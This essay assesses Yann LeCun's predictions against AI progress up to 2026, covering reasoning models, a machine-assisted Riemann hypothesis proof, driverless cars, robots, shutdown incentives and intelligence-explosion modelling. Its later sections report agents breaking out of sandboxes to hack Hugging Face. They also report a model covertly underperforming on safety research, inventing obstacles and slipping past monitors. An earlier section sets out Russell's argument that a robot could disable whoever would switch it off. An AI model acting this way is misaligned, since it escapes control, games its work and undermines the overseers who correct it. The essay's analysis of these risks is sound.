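One reading of these results favours LeCun. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single try, but with hundreds of tries the base models solved as many or more. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could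 already find by luck, and that the ability came from self-supervised training. That explanation is hard to believe for the systems that came a year later, because no plausible number of lucky tries would produce a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859.

LeCun's forecast cannot strictly be judged yet, because nobody has worked out world models for the physical world. But reinforcement learning has been moving in the opposite direction from what he expected.

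### The Riemann hypothesis before the house cat

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs.

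How much credit Claude deserves is disputed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had steered the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

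People also can't learn much from the proof so far. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had published no explanation in ordinary language, and that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages. A version of only 76,000 lines of Lean followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too, using computer checks.

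LeCun gave a reason to discount this sort of achievement in 2022, when he told Fridman that people are terrible at chess and Go. The best Go players once thought they were two or three stones short of perfect play, but machines showed that the gap was nine or ten. People evolved to be good at moving through the world but had no evolutionary need to be good at board games. By that reasoning, a famous proof may show only that people find mathematics hard too.

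That is a fair point about what the proof means, but events still haven't followed the order he expected. Researchers began working on human-style reasoning before machines could match a cat, and they have made much more progress on number 634 on his list of problems, whatever sets people apart from other animals, than on number one, understanding basic physics. His remark that what humans have beyond other animals "cannot be that complicated" has proved more accurate.

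The reason may be that an automatic checker can definitively pass or fail a mathematical proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as expecting the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". No comparable test can check, thousands of times an hour and at no cost, whether a robot has understood a kitchen.

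Paid work is somewhere between the two. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural drawings, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Much of this work is visual and spatial, so whatever these systems lack isn't stopping them from improving quickly at work done on a computer.

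Language models still get some questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collects 544 such questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slight variations. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The 73% partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since each was one that some model had already got wrong. Even so, the main weakness is in visual perception, where LeCun would have expected it. It is also much smaller than the weakness Garrido and colleagues found with their paired videos in early 2025.

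### Driverless cars

LeCun told Fridman that the inefficiency of machine learning is "why we don't have self driving cars". Whether we have them now depends on the meaning of "self-driving". SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. A level-4 car drives itself with nobody ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could.

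Level 4 cars are now in routine commercial use. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how they estimated the human crash rate, but the differences are so large that the cars would probably still have fewer of these crashes even if that estimate were far off.

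Waymo's cars also have clear limits. The company chooses its cities, prepares detailed maps of them and keeps staff on hand to guide the cars in uncertain situations. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but so many of them sent confirmation requests to staff at once that they held up traffic. That month Waymo also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. A new driver might make either mistake, though probably not on the scale of a whole fleet.

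The gap in efficiency is as wide as LeCun said. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo research models on 500,000 hours of driving, 25,000 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice. If we also count the teenager's roughly 90,000 waking hours, the ratio falls to between five and six, although hardly any of those hours had to do with driving.

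The models learned to predict how everyone on the road would move next by comparing their predictions with what happened in the recordings. This is close to self-supervised learning, once other software has picked out the cars and pedestrians. As with language models, errors fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. Prediction has succeeded in driving too, but it has required the large amounts of data that LeCun complained about.

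In the 2022 interview, Fridman praised Tesla's approach of breaking driving into more than a hundred separate tasks. LeCun said there was nothing wrong with refining a product by trial and error when lives depend on it. "That's called engineering," he said. He saw his own work as research that comes well before product development, and was content for others to take five or ten years to accept it.

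### Robots at home

Household robots are much further behind. In 2023 LeCun's example of something AI couldn't learn to do was loading a dishwasher.

The company Physical Intelligence came fairly close in *π0.5* (April 2025). Its two-armed robot on wheels put dishes in the sink and clothes in the basket in homes that it had never seen. The researchers had only about 400 hours of recordings from robots of that kind. They made up the difference with data from other robots and with images and text from the web, and they built on a network that had already learned from pictures and language. The web data helped most with unfamiliar objects. That is awkward for LeCun, because knowledge from captions and sentences carried over to a robot's hands. (V-JEPA 2, his own side's entry, needed far less robot video, but it only moved single objects about on a table.)

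Longer chores are harder for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams had to get a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, with about 200 human demonstrations of each to learn from. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry, which built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. That result is a year old and the field moves quickly, but robots that score 26% in simulation need to improve a lot before people will trust them with housework.

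In July 2026 LeCun posted that there were still no level-5 cars and no robots as smart as a house cat. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagreed.

The post is about what machines can do, while LeCun's example of a teenager learning to drive in 20 hours is about how efficiently they learn. A machine can perform well without learning efficiently. A Waymo car can be safer than a person in Phoenix after 25,000 times the practice, and this inefficiency doesn't affect passengers, because the company trains the system once and copies it into every car. Inefficient learning starts to matter when machines face situations their practice didn't cover, as with the dark traffic lights, or when every home has a different kitchen. LeCun's argument is stronger in these cases. A level-5 car would have to cope with places for which nobody has collected data, so reaching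 level 5 may be the same problem as learning efficiently. But if driving data eventually covers nearly every situation, cars could reach level 5 without learning like a teenager.

LeCun's comparison between machines and cats is harder to assess, because there is still no agreed test of what a cat knows. Some robots can do things a cat can't, such as putting away dishes, but none can be placed in an unfamiliar house, find the food, climb onto the wardrobe and work out by evening which doors open.

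## Whether AI progress could run away, and the dangers

In the 2022 episode, LeCun briefly predicted that machines would take a long time to surpass people and would then give people more power. This suggests slow progress up to that point and modest danger, but he didn't say how fast machines would improve afterward or which people would get the power. He answered those questions mostly in 2019 and 2024.

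### Drives and goals

LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that an autonomous machine would need a world model, some built-in drives, and a "critic", a trained part that predicts how well a situation will turn out. If he reached across the table and pinched Fridman's arm, he said, Fridman wouldn't see it coming. Fridman's capacity for pain evolved, but he would recoil the second time because his critic had learned from the first pinch to predict pain. LeCun concluded that a machine of this kind would have emotions, including fear when its critic predicts something bad.

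In this design engineers choose the drives, so they can leave out the dangerous ones. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already made that argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". Male elephants fight for dominance and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups, but the males aren't thought to be more intelligent. People associate intelligence with dominance, they argued, because it helped our primate ancestors win status. AI has not been through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct. Zador and LeCun did expect other harms, including AI weapons, lost jobs and greater inequality.

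Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in a public discussion on Facebook that a machine needs no such drive to be dangerous. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is *q*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever *q* is above zero, even though the robot has no wish to survive for its own sake.

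LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. In the coffee example, a safeguard could be a penalty *k* for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − *k*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *k* is larger than *q*. This works for a danger that the designers have thought of, but Russell was concerned about the ones they hadn't. His example was LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had set its system to maximise clicks, and that turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun thought this example supported his own view, because the company noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

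By the end, their positions were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective and that people must be able to change it. That same year, he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pursued an objective without the right constraints. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

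The critic module in LeCun's design makes Russell's point easier to see. A critic that has learned to predict whether the coffee will arrive will also learn that a robot that is switched off won't deliver it. It will therefore rate being switched off as a bad outcome, and by LeCun's account the robot will then have something like fear of it. LeCun told Russell that this self-preservation disappears once the coffee is delivered. That is true of a single errand, but a robot with a permanent job would always have a reason to avoid being switched off.

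Philosophers still dispute part of the wider argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine might let people rewrite its objective, which would help LeCun's case. Their argument doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which still has its goal when the person reaches for the switch.

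### Guardrails and turbojets

LeCun gave his fullest case against "AI doomers" in March 2024, in his third conversation with Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that future systems would choose their actions by optimising an objective, and that engineers would write guardrails into it. These would include obeying people, except when that would hurt someone else. He expected the guardrails to be wrong sometimes and engineers to fix them, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that one slight mistake would kill everybody.

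He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades by refining the design, without first finding a general theory of turbojet safety. He had used the comparison before, saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Fortune, 2023).

The comparison works as long as engineers can see the failures and survive them. A cracked turbine blade behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, and after a crash, investigators are still alive to find the cause. Russell's robot differs on both counts because it gains by stopping the person who would correct it.

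LeCun also made a large concession in 2024, when he said that any of Fridman's listeners who objected that language models are not controllable would be right. His guardrails are meant for a different design, which has a world model and an explicit objective. Even if they would work in that design, they don't make today's language models safe.

He also argued that well-behaved AI systems would police the rogue ones. In 2019 he told Russell that a machine built only to stop a dangerous machine would win every time, given similar computing resources. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took Russell's objection to be that the police machines could have badly chosen objectives too, and would also be armed.

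LeCun thought the condition about similar resources would hold because ideas spread quickly in the industry. Other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months, and staff carry knowledge from one company to the next. He worried more that a few companies would control everyone's AI assistants, and through them most of what people read, which is why he wanted companies to release their models openly. Fridman asked about nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun replied that AI was "not going to be an event" but continuous progress. If he is wrong about that, one developer could get so far ahead that nobody else's AI could police its systems.

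### The intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that LeCun might be wrong dates from 1965. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Those would design better ones still, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

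A small model shows what the word "unquestionably" takes for granted. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems at AI research, and suppose they do all of that research themselves. Their ability then grows at a rate that depends on how much of it they already have:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*ᵖ

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability contributes to further improvement. If ability doubles, improvement becomes 1.4 times as fast when *p* is 0.5, twice as fast when *p* is 1, and four times as fast when *p* is 2. The table starts at *A* = 1, with *c* = 0.1 per year.

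| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | No limit |

With *p* = 2, ability passes 100 about five weeks before the end of year ten and then grows without limit. In practice, chips and electricity would run out first, but progress could be extremely fast before they did.

So the dispute is largely about whether *p* is above 1. Yudkowsky describes the question as one about the returns on reinvesting intelligence, which economists split into two effects. More research effort speeds up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Suppose the percentage growth rate rises with effort to the power *g* and falls with ability to the power *h*. If the AI systems supply the effort, then effort grows in step with *A*, and *p* = 1 + *g* − *h*. Good's explosion needs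 *g* to be larger than *h*, so that the extra research more than makes up for the harder problems, but his argument gives no reason to expect this.

Even then, the explosion may be a long way off. For any *p* above 1, ability becomes unlimited after 1/(*c*(*p* − 1)) years. With the same *c* and *p* = 1.1, this takes a century, and ability reaches only 2.87 after ten years.

LeCun's remark that AI won't be an "event" doesn't settle whether progress could run away. He was arguing against the idea that somebody will discover a secret, switch on a machine and have superintelligence that day. Growth in the *p* = 2 column is smooth throughout, with no such day, and for the first few years it looks much like growth in the other two columns.

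LeCun made a better objection while discussing a different question. In 2024 he said that intelligence is a collection of skills, which nobody can measure with a single number. An orangutan, for example, is better than a person at living in a forest. This is a good reason to distrust any model with one *A* for everything. But the loop needs only one of these skills, AI research, which people do at computers and can often check with a test. Language models have improved fastest at this kind of work, as their mathematical proofs show. Even if LeCun is right that machines lack a cat's common sense, they might still become very good at building other machines.

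### Signs of acceleration so far

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify the loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and estimated how far AI could then advance through better software alone. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These are careful guesses, because nobody has measured *g* or *h* for research done by machines.

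The main reason to expect less is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people still do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job gets only ten times faster.

Experiments may be the slow part of AI research, because they need scarce computing power however clever the researcher is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One version of their analysis suggested that extra research labour can stand in for computing power, which leaves room for an intelligence explosion. Another version, which allowed for the growing size of leading models, suggested that it can't, which mostly rules an explosion out.

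Google DeepMind has published some of the most direct measurements. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no time at all, and every change had once taken equally long, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. (AI helps with the 88% too, so the real gain could be larger.)

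A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to compare with the October measurements.

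The October finding is good evidence that no runaway had begun at one leading company, but weak evidence about whether one will. This is because the number in the table after one year of growth is almost the same for every value of *p*, and because the model applies only when AI does the research, which was mostly not the case at DeepMind.

The same figures look like stronger evidence against the most confident forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and LeCun said language models would never reach it. Three months before Amodei's year was up, DeepMind still needed people for most of its code changes.

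LeCun gave no date for his "long time", though in 2024 he said human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Other forecasters broadly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events.

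These dates apply only if the milestone comes this century. They also exclude physical work, where LeCun thinks machines are furthest behind, so his own milestone, which covers every domain, should come later still. On the other hand, the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's run of mathematical proofs. The forecasts show that "a long time" was still a mainstream view in the spring of 2026, though that view may be wrong.

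### The incidents of 2026

AI systems have already caused trouble, well before 2050. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was one of several incidents that year in which agents went beyond what their developers intended.

These incidents did not worry LeCun. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Their developers had meant to confine them to sandboxes, closed-off environments for testing, but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and called the incidents "totally preventable". The headline is slightly inaccurate. In the article, and in a second account by Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, his "zero concerns"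 are about these incidents. He also said he was not worried "at all" about extinction.

He thinks the warnings themselves do harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. That is a reason to be careful about what we tell teenagers, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Forlini notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, LeCun is now the only one who isn't deeply concerned.

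LeCun's explanation of the hack may well be right. An agent pursuing a goal will sometimes exploit a gap in security, and better security would have stopped this one. But this is close to Russell's 2019 point that a system can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it has. It also weakens LeCun's reply to Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, because LeCun now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

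OpenAI described a different kind of failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop coincided with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

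This doesn't contradict what LeCun said about the July hack, which involved different agents and a different kind of task. But it counts against the more general idea that AI agents do what people ask, so developers need only build better sandboxes, because a sandbox can confine an agent but can't make it do its best work.

The finding is also a problem for two of his older arguments. He expected engineers to correct AI bit by bit, as they did with turbojets, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and engineers can't correct a fault they haven't noticed. He also expected good AI systems to help control bad ones, but this model was holding back on safety research in particular.

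Nobody at OpenAI meant to give the model this tendency. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company didn't find the exact cause. So training can produce unwanted behaviour that no engineer built in, which counts against the claim that machines will have only the drives people give them. But this tendency is very different from a drive to dominate. OpenAI measured how well the model worked, not whether it would seek power, so the result helps little in judging LeCun's view of extinction.
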